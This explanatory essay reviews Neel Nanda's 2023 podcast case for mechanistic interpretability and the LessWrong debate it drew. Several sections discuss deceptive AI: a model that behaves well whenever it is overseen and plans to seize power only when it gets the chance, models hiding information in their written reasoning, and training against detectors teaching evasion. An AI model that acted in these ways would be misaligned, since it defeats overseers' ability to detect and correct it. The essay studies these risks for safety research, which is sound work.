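# Neel Nanda's 2023 defence of mechanistic interpretability on The Inside View, and its critics

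## The interview and Nanda's case for looking inside models

On 21 September 2023 Michaël Trazzi's podcast The Inside View released *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023), a conversation lasting just over two hours. Nanda was a research engineer at Google DeepMind. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge, spent a year on AI safety internships, and then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, whom he credits with founding the field. Trazzi and Nanda had recorded the conversation some weeks earlier. In the transcript, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Trazzi turns one of Nanda's asides into a mock headline and dates it 3 August. If they recorded the interview that day, nothing in it can be a reply to the best-known critique of the field's safety case, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posted on the forum LessWrong two weeks later,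 on 17 August.

A neural network is a program that nobody writes line by line. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but it is hard to say what they compute. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained network has learned. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in February 2023, Nanda compared this to recovering a program's source code from the compiled binary. He described it to Trazzi as a bold hypothesis that training produces algorithms, and that the ones that fit most naturally into a network's linear algebra make sense to humans. The second claim is riskier, because a network might run a definite algorithm that no human could follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,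 2026), a survey of the field, still classes the field's core assumptions as hypotheses without rigorous proof.

In AI safety, a theory of impact, or theory of change, is an account of how a line of research would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nanda's theory for such work depends heavily on the claim that models can be reverse-engineered at all, and he had one main piece of evidence for that claim.

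### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This is like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 − 113). The network had one layer, with four attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the input) and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest.

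What it learned was to place the numbers on a circle. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represent the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point that has turned through the angle wa. This takes no knowledge of trigonometry. Only 113 inputs exist, as Nanda pointed out to Trazzi, so a lookup table of 113 values will do. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these quantities together and combine the products:

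cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a+b))

The left side of each identity uses a and b separately, while the right side uses only their sum, so the network adds two numbers by composing two rotations. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. The number 60 is then a turn of 191.2 degrees and 70 a turn of 223.0. Together they make 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. The first identity gives 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59, which is the cosine of both 414.2 and 54.2 degrees. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 113 units make a full turn and leave the position on the circle unchanged.

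To read off the answer, the network computes cos(w(a+b−c)) for every candidate c from 0 to 112, using a third identity of the same family:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This quantity reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high, as 18 does with 0.998 when k = 1. The network in the main experiment therefore used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and summed the scores. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 nearly ties with the correct one, but at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so its total is clearly lower.

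Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's computation. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the network's error rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, as one would expect if the rest was noise. If the explanation is right, the outputs should also depend on only ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they removed those ten, the network did worse than uniform guessing. However, a single frequency describes only 433 of the 512 neurons well, and the cosine formula leaves 5% of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

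The experiment had a second result that bears more directly on safety. Networks trained on this task show "grokking": they memorise the training examples early, fail on everything else for thousands of passes through the data, and then rather abruptly succeed. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each moment. The rotation circuit formed gradually between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, but scores on unseen pairs stayed bad during that time, so test scores alone would not have revealed the change. The scores improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. However, the measure depended on knowing the finished algorithm, and the researchers had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

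Nanda told The Inside View that he had started without knowing what the algorithm would be, and that the result was a proof of concept that the ambitious agenda was "even remotely possible". That seems about right. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, his first write-up of the work, he was proud of it but thought that people often overrate it, because a small model trained on a clean algorithmic task is an unusually easy case. Going by the dimensions in the paper, the network had roughly 227,000 weights, while OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion. It is also possible to list every input the small network will ever receive and to know the correct output in advance, neither of which is possible for a system that writes prose.

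In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks similar to Nanda's to add modulo 59 and found that one with its attention held constant used a different method. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The method is unreliable when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where the slices meet. On the circles that Zhong and colleagues isolated, the formula for this "Pizza" method accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for Nanda's "Clock".

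Later findings are more favourable to the toy model. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza are two low-level versions of the same abstract procedure. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that three large language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a method related to the Clock. In the interview, Nanda relied on a different case of transfer, the induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated text. If "Nanda" followed "Neel" earlier in a document, it predicts "Nanda" after the next "Neel". He and his colleagues at Anthropic first found it in a two-layer network, and he had since seen it in models of up to 70 billion parameters. These are good reasons to study small networks, but they concern only fragments of what a large model does, and a safety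 case requires much more.

### Superposition and probes

The main technical obstacle, and in Nanda's view probably the biggest open problem in the field, was that language models do not come apart into obvious pieces. In the addition network most neurons served one frequency. In a language model a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things; Nanda's illustration was one that fires for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for Barack Obama and for list variables in Python code. The favoured explanation is superposition, a network's storing of more features than it has dimensions, by using overlapping directions. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".)

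A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, since activity along one registers faintly along others. Nanda explained why a network can tolerate this interference. If two features share a dimension and each appears independently with probability p, both appear together with probability p², which is confusing, and exactly one appears with probability 2p(1−p), which is manageable. If p is one in a thousand, the confusing case arises once in a million inputs and the manageable one about once in five hundred.

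*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks. The networks had to pass many features through a narrow layer and recover them on the other side, and they represented more features than the layer had dimensions once the features were rare enough. Nanda admired the work but doubted that the tidy geometric arrangements it found would occur in real models. Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

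A less laborious way of looking inside a model is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect one property. For example, a probe might be trained on the activity for thousands of words to separate nouns from verbs. If it succeeds, the activity contains that information. Nanda had two objections to the inference people usually draw from this. First, the success is a correlation, and doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe has found. Second, a powerful probe can compute the property itself. If GPT-3 were attached as a "probe" to a very stupid model, it would separate nouns from verbs very well, but because of GPT-3's abilities rather than the model's. This is the reason for preferring linear probes, which only look for a direction and can compute very little.

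His Othello example shows another weakness. Other researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game and found that linear probes for "this square is black" failed, although more complicated probes worked. Nanda discovered that the network represented each piece as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for that property worked well. Nobody had tried probing for it before. A probe for deception could miss it for the same reason, with more serious consequences.

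### The 2022 list

To explain the purpose of this research, Nanda could draw on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which he had posted in 2022 while at Anthropic. It collects arguments he had heard for how interpretability research might reduce existential risk. He refers to 19 theories in the introduction, but the list now has 20. He wrote the post in one to three hours and called the thoughts in it scattered and early.

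Several entries are about checking models. Developers could audit a finished model and deploy it only if it passed, check specifically for deception, or inspect a model during training and stop a run that was going wrong. Other entries involve changing the training itself, for instance by rewarding a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons, or by including an interpretability tool in the score that training optimises. The scientific benefits are richer evidence for everyone else working on alignment, better extrapolation from present systems to future ones, and "microscope AI", in which people train a system on a hard problem, read its solution out of the weights and never deploy it. Other benefits are social. Clear examples of a misaligned model might persuade sceptics or support a slowdown, rival laboratories might trust one another more if they could inspect each other's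 systems, and regulators would have something to test. One entry is the question of whether understanding a black box needs a theory of impact at all.

A small discussion group rated 19 of these. It put "force-multiplier on alignment research" first, auditing for deception second and trust between rival developers last, though Nanda warned against taking such quick ratings seriously. He later wrote that the post was meant to show how many routes there are, and that having several in mind is better than reasoning backwards from one specific and fragile story. He has a point, but most of the 20 routes depend on the same ability, to read large models reliably, and would fail together without it.

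### The deception argument

Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, had its own section only at the end of the interview. Trazzi asked what good question he had missed, and Nanda said Trazzi had not asked why mechanistic interpretability matters for alignment. Nanda first partly dismissed his own question, saying that theories of change are overrated and that one should do good science and assume good things will follow. He began his "actual answer" with the general point that people are building powerful systems they do not understand, and that he would feel better if they did. He joked about finding the evil neuron and switching it off, but immediately said he did not think this would work.

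The use that most excited him was auditing for deception. A deceptive model, in this sense, is one that behaves well because people are checking it, while pursuing other aims. His argument was short, and it goes roughly like this:

1. To call a model aligned is to make a claim about the algorithms it runs internally.
2. A sufficiently capable model with other aims has an incentive to tell people what they want to hear, and can do so in a way that looks exactly like the behaviour of an aligned model.
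3. The only difference between the two models is then in the internal algorithm.
4. So there will eventually be a point at which the only way to tell whether a system is aligned is to interpret what is going on inside it.

The word "exactly" in the second premise can't be taken literally, because a model that behaved like an aligned one in every situation would do no harm, and there would be nothing to detect. The premise must mean that the model behaves identically in every situation its overseers can stage, but differently in some situation they can't. That requires a model that can tell tests from real use almost without error. Some future system may well be able to do this, but that is an empirical claim about a level of skill, and Nanda said only that it would happen "eventually". He had been more guarded in February, when he told AXRP that mechanistic interpretability was not obviously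 the only path to understanding such systems.

The conclusion also leaves open whether looking inside will succeed. Nanda discussed this in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, where he observed that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. A model with flawless outputs might therefore still be easy to catch by examining its internals, just as he would have no idea how to hide his thoughts from aliens who could read his mind. He also recorded the opposing intuition, that a mind aware of being observed might learn to avoid incriminating thoughts and reach the same ends by habit.

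The argument also leaves open what sort of inspection is needed, and Trazzi pressed this point by bringing up an earlier guest, Collin Burns. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and his colleagues, introduced a method that takes a question and attaches the answer "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then looks for a direction in the model's activity along which the two behave like a statement and its negation. The method needs no human labels for which answer is true. According to Trazzi, Burns hoped that such a probe could reveal when a model was lying.

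Nanda put this method in a different category from his own work. He thought it took little effort, scaled well, and was better than nothing but very far from foolproof. It was worth trying because it would be embarrassing if it worked and nobody had tried it. He complained that it lacked a detailed explanation of why the probe tracks what it is meant to track. The complaint was fair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how the method can settle on some other prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge. Nanda saw mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, as an ambitious bet on really understanding the system, which might prove impossible. He said he intended no value judgement by the comparison. His own team later moved some way towards the less demanding approach, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

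Earlier in the conversation, answering a listener's question, Nanda had guessed how far the ambitious bet could go. He thought people could in theory take anything done by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and answer most reasonable questions about why it did it and what it was capable of. He thought the bottleneck was much more the researchers' lack of skill than anything inherently uninterpretable in the model. He expected this to hold, more or less, up to human-level systems, because most of what models do is not conceptually hard. He was more pessimistic about systems beyond that level, and thought people probably couldn't interpret one that had worked out the equivalent of twenty-second-century quantum mechanics. His largest piece of evidence that complete understanding was possible was still the network that does addition.

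In his closing remarks, Nanda returned to the other uses of interpretability. Its tools could help the people who rate a model's answers see whether it had done the right thing for the right reasons. Researchers could build demonstrations of misalignment to show policymakers and other laboratories a system that looks aligned but is not. They could also test for situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is being trained or tested. But he weakened these as arguments for his own programme by conceding that none of them needs the full ambitious version, and that someone whose priority was any one of them might sensibly not choose blue-skies reverse-engineering.

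He carried on because he thought the work was worth trying and was getting traction. By his count, only 30 to 50 people were doing it, and he had earlier said it would be absurd for humanity to be killed by a system it could have understood but had barely tried to understand. He also said that the field might completely fail and that "anyone who's counting on us to solve it should please not". Day to day, he preferred to work on superposition and sound experimental method without thinking very hard about a detailed theory of change.

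## The 2023 objections on LessWrong and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, began by answering Nanda's 2022 list and ended up criticising the whole field. Segerie taught interpretability on AI safety courses and thought he had steered too many students into it. He thanked Nanda, among others, for feedback, and warned readers that he had erred towards overly strong claims to give people something precise to dispute. He concluded, more mildly than his title suggests, that some researchers should go on studying the insides of models, but that the field was drawing people away from work that would reduce the risk more, above all governance and building a culture of caution.

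### Other ways to the same goals

Segerie's broadest complaint was that people could probably achieve their goals for interpretability better by other means. In the appendix to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he went through Nanda's list and wrote "Not the most direct way" six times. He recommended governance work for building trust between rival laboratories, and evaluations, which test what a model does without examining how it does it, for getting developers to check their systems before release. He also cited a survey of expert opinion on 50 proposed practices for AI laboratories, none of which mentioned interpretability.

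He was equally sceptical that interpretability would help people predict future systems. He argued that researchers had noticed grokking before they explained it, and had found the sudden arrival of induction through ordinary performance measurements. He was right about the order of events. Researchers could detect a change in Nanda's addition network that test scores missed, but only if they already knew the algorithm the network eventually learned.

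Stephen Casper had made a related case in February 2023 in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which Segerie reread before writing his own post. Casper judged interpretability tools by their practical use and found that practitioners rarely used them. By Segerie's summary, he also criticised mechanistic interpretability for toy examples, cherry-picked problems and methods that need too much human effort to scale. Casper also objected to judging the field by more lenient standards than other research. Segerie gave the example of a recent paper in which researchers broke the safety training of leading chatbots without interpreting anything inside them. He thought the AI safety community would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had done the same by studying a model's internals.

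Much of this criticism was fair in 2023, but it applies to some items on Nanda's list more than others. There are probably more direct routes to trust, norms and regulation. The criticism applies less to deception, because more behavioural tests would not expose the model Nanda describes, which already passes them all.

Segerie had asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI in particular what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered in a comment on the post, speaking only for himself. He saw the work as a bet that researchers would gain new "affordances", or abilities, which they could use to build new alignment methods or improve old ones. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. If a tool could show what topics a model was considering, the model's opponent could attack its internal reasoning as well as its stated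 argument, though Shah said it was unclear how much this would add to cross-examination. He said interpretability might also help after a "warning shot", an alarming incident short of catastrophe, by showing whether the model had deceived people or had lacked a relevant fact.

Shah's defence covers only part of Nanda's programme. He was talking about interpretability in general, and he mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's pessimistic comment about mechanistic interpretability. He had also become less excited about working out by hand how a model performs an algorithmic task, the kind of work Nanda became known for. He preferred practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them.

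He also pointed out that Segerie's objections would apply to almost any technique for building aligned models, and suggested the title should have said "alignment" instead of "interpretability". Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and had picked interpretability partly because he wanted a narrow topic to practise his writing on.

### Catching a deceptive model

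In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), the transcript of a debate with Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, the moderator invited Segerie to open with his strongest argument. Segerie argued that auditing for deception is out of reach. To show how far away it is, he used an eight-level scale from *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. On Segerie's reading, only levels 7 and 8 offer any means of combating deception. He placed the field at level 2 and said there were already negative results at level 4. The levels describe goals, so the gap between 2 and 7 doesn't measure how much work remains, but nobody in the exchange claimed that the field was close.

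Segerie also took from Hubinger the deeper objection that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. It may behave well simply because it has concluded that doing so is to its advantage wherever there is an overseer. It would start thinking about seizing power only when it had the opportunity.

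Nanda's premise still holds, since the two models differ in what their weights would make them do, but the inspectors' job becomes much harder. Nanda had suggested in his list that people might detect deception by looking at "random bits" of a model, even if full auditing proved too hard. If Hubinger is right, watching a well-behaved model's activity could reveal nothing, and inspectors would have to work out from the weights how it would act in situations that nobody has staged. That is close to the complete reverse-engineering that this entry on the list was supposed to avoid.

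Segerie wanted to make deception unlikely in the first place. He expected that the first human-level systems could not plan a catastrophe in a single pass through the network and would have to write out much of their reasoning in English. People could then monitor the text, which he thought far easier than probing the model's internals. Fabien Roger, who had set out hypotheses of this kind, gave them a 20% chance of being true. Segerie put the chance nearer 60% and wanted regulation to make them true. He also discussed "cognitive emulation", which would build a strong system out of weaker models that exchange messages in plain English. He conceded that models can skip steps in their written reasoning or hide information in it, and that cognitive emulation would quite likely be extremely hard to engineer.

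Hubinger, whose work Segerie had used against the field, replied that he mostly disagreed with the post. He thought detecting deception with interpretability was very hard, but that the alternatives were even harder. He argued that a model need not write out its deception legibly. Even if it did, developers would have to respond, and training the model not to write such things might teach it to hide its deception better. He hoped interpretability might let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they wanted.

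Segerie had already quoted a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster that training a model against what an interpretability tool detects also trains it to evade the tool. Hubinger's warning about written reasoning therefore applies to internal reasoning too, unless internal reasoning is much harder for training to disguise. Nanda thought it might be, because a model gets no feedback on its internal representations, but this no longer holds once a tool's readings influence training. Inspection is more reliable if developers keep it out of training and use it only as a check.

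### Danger in the combination

Enumerative safety is the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous ones. Segerie thought it could not work even in principle, because a feature is not dangerous by itself. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the system may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise guns. People fear broad abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, which draw on many harmless parts. A model's situational awareness probably includes the date, its location and what its users need, and removing those would make the product worse. A system could also deceive people through interactions between parts that are each harmless.

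He added that nobody had properly defined what a feature is. If models use superposition, inspectors can't go through the neurons one at a time. They would have to search sets of neurons or directions, and there are far too many of those. Researchers had already tried to label the neurons of vision models automatically, but most neurons were hard to describe simply, and in his view the work had not changed how anyone made vision systems safer.

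Hardly anyone defended the strategy. The alignment researcher Abram Demski, who read the post to see whether it would talk him out of interpretability work, agreed with Segerie about this version of enumerative safety. He was more interested in finding where a system represents its goal and changing it, a plan that Segerie himself had called promising. Nanda gave his view in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue published on LessWrong on 1 December 2023. He was also fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety, and thought it would have to account for something like 99.9% of a model before anyone could be confident that the model was safe.

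### How much the explanations explain

Segerie cited two of reverse-engineering's best-known successes as evidence that it was not on course. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and the circuit accounts for its preference for Mary over John. Segerie pointed out that the circuit does not explain why the model considers those two names in the first place. It covers one word of output in a small model, and he estimated that fully explaining the circuit and the method would take a three-hour video.

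His other example was a study of induction heads in a two-layer model. The researchers tested their explanation by swapping in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implied this should make no difference, then measured how much of the model's performance survived. After they refined the explanation four times, 86% of the performance survived. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a reason to doubt that this was a good score.

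His argument depends on how people calculate the score. A language model's loss is its penalty for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The share of performance that an explanation recovers is

(baseline loss − loss using the explanation) / (baseline loss − loss of the full model)

where the baseline is something crude, such as guessing each word by how common it is. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7.0, a leading model 2.0 and its weaker predecessor 2.1. (These figures are invented.) The predecessor then scores (7.0 − 2.1)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 98%, although nobody has explained anything about the leading model. Basic grammar and common phrases earn most of the score, and even a poor model has those. In the dialogue Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 recovering less than 98% would perform about as well as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, though he said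 he should double-check the numbers. Such an explanation could leave out everything that made GPT-4 more worrying than GPT-3.5.

In his comments on Segerie's post, Greenblatt had said that to succeed, researchers should be able to pick a part of the model at random and explain it well enough to recover well above 99% of the loss. He thought the full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The published successes were on hand-picked parts and fell far short of the 99% standard. A well-known account of "curve detectors", neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines, explained about half of the loss. Because each further improvement in loss takes much more training than the last, he thought the account probably captured well under a tenth of what training had built into those neurons.

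Demski's answer to this kind of evidence was that researchers "can just do better work". Logically this is right, because poor results so far do not refute a theory of impact, but they do make it less likely to succeed. Nanda took those results seriously in a discussion with Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, moderated by LessWrong's Oliver Habryka. Nanda agreed at the start that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability itself, but hesitated to call it "very far" from useful. By the end he called the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a compelling point, and said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that the field needed to explain 99% of performance.

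Nanda was not convinced, because an explanation of the gist, or of one important part, might be enough for many purposes. He suspected that the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that matter for safety come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right, and much less from its being 1% better everywhere. He also thought the test might damage performance, because replacing some of a model's activity puts the rest into an unfamiliar state. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the test when the explanation could be wrong.

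Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating words. His students could recover 77% of its effect by restricting it to that kind of behaviour, but only 30 to 40% with a more specific account. He also defended induction heads as a sign that models have real structure, while granting that they probably do other things too. Shlegeris guessed that a short program doing strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of such a head's effect, and Greenblatt thought that was about right. On these figures, a more accurate explanation has to be less simple, which makes it somewhat less useful to a human inspector.

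The important differences may well lie in a few places, but an overall percentage cannot show whether an explanation covers those places. Shlegeris therefore proposed a more direct test. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does well and a small one does badly, extract an explanation from the large model, and see whether it could bring the small one 80% of the way to the large one's performance. He and Greenblatt expected this to fail. Nanda was interested, but not very optimistic either.

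### Working back from uses

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, rejected Segerie's whole way of arguing. In a comment on the post, he wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to give a practical case for astronomy. He thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little pursuing whatever helped them understand the world. He considered interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, which he thought was enough to recommend it.

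Segerie replied that this "proves too much", since one could defend any line of basic research in the same way, and someone still has to choose which research to pursue. Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality. This criterion excludes some research, so it partly answers Segerie's complaint. Casper shared Ngo's hopes, but said that people had been expressing similar ones for more than seven years and that the results did not match the effort.

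The two sides were closer on how many people should work on interpretability. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects on ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, had been about interpretability, and Ngo agreed that people were probably giving the field too much weight. ARENA's organiser objected that the projects were meant to build engineering skills and give students experience of group work, and that students had chosen interpretability partly because they spent so much time around people who did it. That explanation makes the figure weaker evidence about careers, but it somewhat supports Segerie's suspicion that newcomers drifted into the field without asking what it was for.

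Nanda reviewed his list at the end of 2023. He acknowledged Segerie's extensive criticism but did not answer it point by point, and said he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. This fits what he had told The Inside View about doing good science and assuming that good things would follow. Defending the research this way is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the research is heading for a particular result, which the deception argument requires.

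### From insufficient tests to successful inspection

Even if every premise of Nanda's deception argument is true, there may be no way to tell whether a system is aligned. The failure of behavioural tests is a reason to want inspection to work, but not evidence that it will. Segerie could accept all of Nanda's premises and draw the opposite practical conclusion, that nobody should build a system whose safety depends on a method that doesn't yet exist.

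Whether inspection can work depends on its purpose. One good lead may be enough to show that a model is deceptive. Greenblatt suggested in the dialogue that interpretability might help researchers construct a situation in which a deceptive model would try to take over. They could then run the model in that situation, and its behaviour would be strong evidence even if they understood little else about the network.

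Showing that a model is not deceptive is much harder, because the deception could be in a part nobody has explained. Greenblatt thought that even a complete translation of the model into a huge program, with every variable understandable, might not rule it out, since the pieces could interact in ways nobody foresaw. Even if the field did well, he thought its evidence was unlikely to shift his odds against deception by more than a factor of ten. If someone began with a 20% chance of deception, or odds of one to four, a shift that large would give odds of one to forty, or a 2.4% chance. That is useful evidence but not a strong basis for releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe.

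Testing the tools in advance is also difficult. Researchers can build deceptive models and try to catch them, but Shlegeris argued that models built using only simple methods may be easier to catch than ones that arise naturally. But if the builders may use any method, they can design a model specifically to defeat the tools, which may then fail even though they would have caught a naturally deceptive model.

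Habryka suggested a more modest use, which was to ask a model an innocuous question and see whether the neurons associated with murder and deception activate. Greenblatt replied that a probe would do this better, without requiring anyone to reverse-engineer the model. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's activity into many rarely active features, and Nanda would trust one of those features somewhat more than a probe. But he expected that approach to be harder and less reliable, because deception would probably split into many smaller features that shade into ordinary reasoning about other people.

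## The dispute over whether interpretability speeds up AI progress

Most of Segerie's objections were that interpretability would achieve too little. Other critics worried that it might work, and would most benefit people building more powerful systems. When safety research helps others build more powerful AI, this side effect is called a capability externality. Nanda and Trazzi did not discuss this concern in their interview, but Nanda gave his views in writing, mostly on LessWrong in 2023 and again in 2026.

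The argument starts from the premise that people who understand why something works are better placed to improve it. In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (Chan co-wrote Nanda's paper on the addition network) published *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which describes three ways interpretability could speed up AI progress. A finding could directly make networks more capable, though they knew of no example. It could give somebody else the idea for an improvement, and they knew of two papers whose authors had confirmed this. Or interpretability tools could speed up ordinary development by letting engineers see sooner whether a model had learned what they wanted. They added that most advances had come from rough intuitions and trial and error, without any detailed understanding of networks.

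This matters mainly if each discovery helps capabilities more than safety. Segerie thought it would, because capability is much easier to optimise. Engineers can check whether a new idea improves a model's scores, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether it makes the model safer. Far more people also work on capabilities than on safety, so they may exploit a published insight first.

That last step is weaker than it looks. One commenter on a later LessWrong post pointed out that a problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little. A workable approach to a problem with few solutions could be very valuable. The imbalance in numbers also gives some support to the other side, since a small field has more to gain from recruiting people and sharing its results.

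### How much to keep private

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if the field ever made enough progress to matter, he expected it to find serious capability improvements before it made anyone safe. He wanted researchers to share results freely within a network whose members had promised not to use them to build stronger systems.

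Hobbhahn and Chan preferred to decide case by case how widely to share findings. Researchers could show a risky finding to a few trusted people, post a less risky one on LessWrong, and send safe work to academic conferences. They considered probes and finding another circuit fairly safe, and general insights into how networks work more dangerous. A breakthrough on superposition, for example, might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They warned that a lack of harm so far proves little, because a few discoveries probably account for most of the effect, good or bad. Olah described a similar procedure at Anthropic, which weighed each release separately and had a formal review for difficult cases.

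Lucius Bushnaq, who also contributed to the post, doubted that anyone could sort findings this way. He thought that to detect deception, researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. People who could do that would probably also know how to build much better models. On this view, the field has been harmless so far only because it has achieved so little, and researchers should agree on rules for secrecy before they need them.

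In May 2023, Nicholas Kross proposed rules of thumb for judging which work is dangerous. He argued that work is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier to train, or if it clarifies how a model thinks without giving people a reliable way to change it. Work is less dangerous if it helps people steer a model, or makes a model they rely on safer but less powerful. The rule about clarifying a model's thinking is hard to accept. It would count an audit for deception as dangerous because the audit provides no way to change the model, although a developer who finds deception can refuse to release it. Steering is also not obviously safe, because a model that follows instructions more closely is a better product.

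Segerie drew on both Soares and Kross for the section on harm in his August post. He argued that once interpretability became useful, it would be too dangerous to publish. He also thought it was already helping capabilities research. His example was the "logit lens", a method for reading a model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers. He knew of no oversight system that used it to detect deception, but he had found a paper that used nearly the same method to make models run faster. He also listed harms unrelated to capabilities. Attractive results could give researchers a false sense of understanding, and a laboratory's safety work could make the rest of its business look respectable.

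Rohin Shah correctly replies that dual use is a problem for any technique for building aligned models. Methods that make a model do what its developers want tend to make it more useful, and therefore more profitable. His point removes the case for singling out interpretability, but it doesn't show that the harm is small.

### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best-documented example involves induction heads, which Nanda had worked on at Anthropic. To continue repeated text, an induction head uses the output of another attention head in an earlier layer. That earlier head copies into each token's position some information about the token before it (a token is a word or part of one). In "Neel Nanda", the position of "Nanda" therefore also contains information about "Neel". When "Neel" appears again, the induction head matches it to that information and makes "Nanda" more likely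 as the next output.

Attention allows this kind of search because it can compare every token with every earlier one, but the computation this takes grows with n² for a text of n tokens. State space models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the earlier text, can be trained with computation that grows with n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, the computation for attention rises a hundredfold, compared with about thirteenfold for training a state space model.

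In 2022 these models, which need less computing power, were still worse at language. "Hungry Hungry Hippos", published that December to introduce the H3 architecture, used small artificial tasks to find out why. In one task, associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, b 4, c 7", then sees "b" and has to answer "4". An induction head can do this, and the paper sketches a two-layer attention model that solves the task, crediting Anthropic's work for the construction. Existing state space models struggled to recall particular earlier tokens and to compare tokens across a text.

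H3 was designed to do both. One component shifts the sequence so that the model can combine a token with the one before it, and another stores the result. The model then multiplies what it has stored by a signal from the current token to pick out the matching item. The shift works roughly like the earlier attention head, and the multiplication roughly like the induction head.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* brought the example to LessWrong on 20 September 2023, the day before Trazzi released his interview. It also discusses H3's successor, Hyena, whose authors thanked researchers for inspiring work on how transformers function, citing the induction-heads paper and Nanda's paper on grokking.

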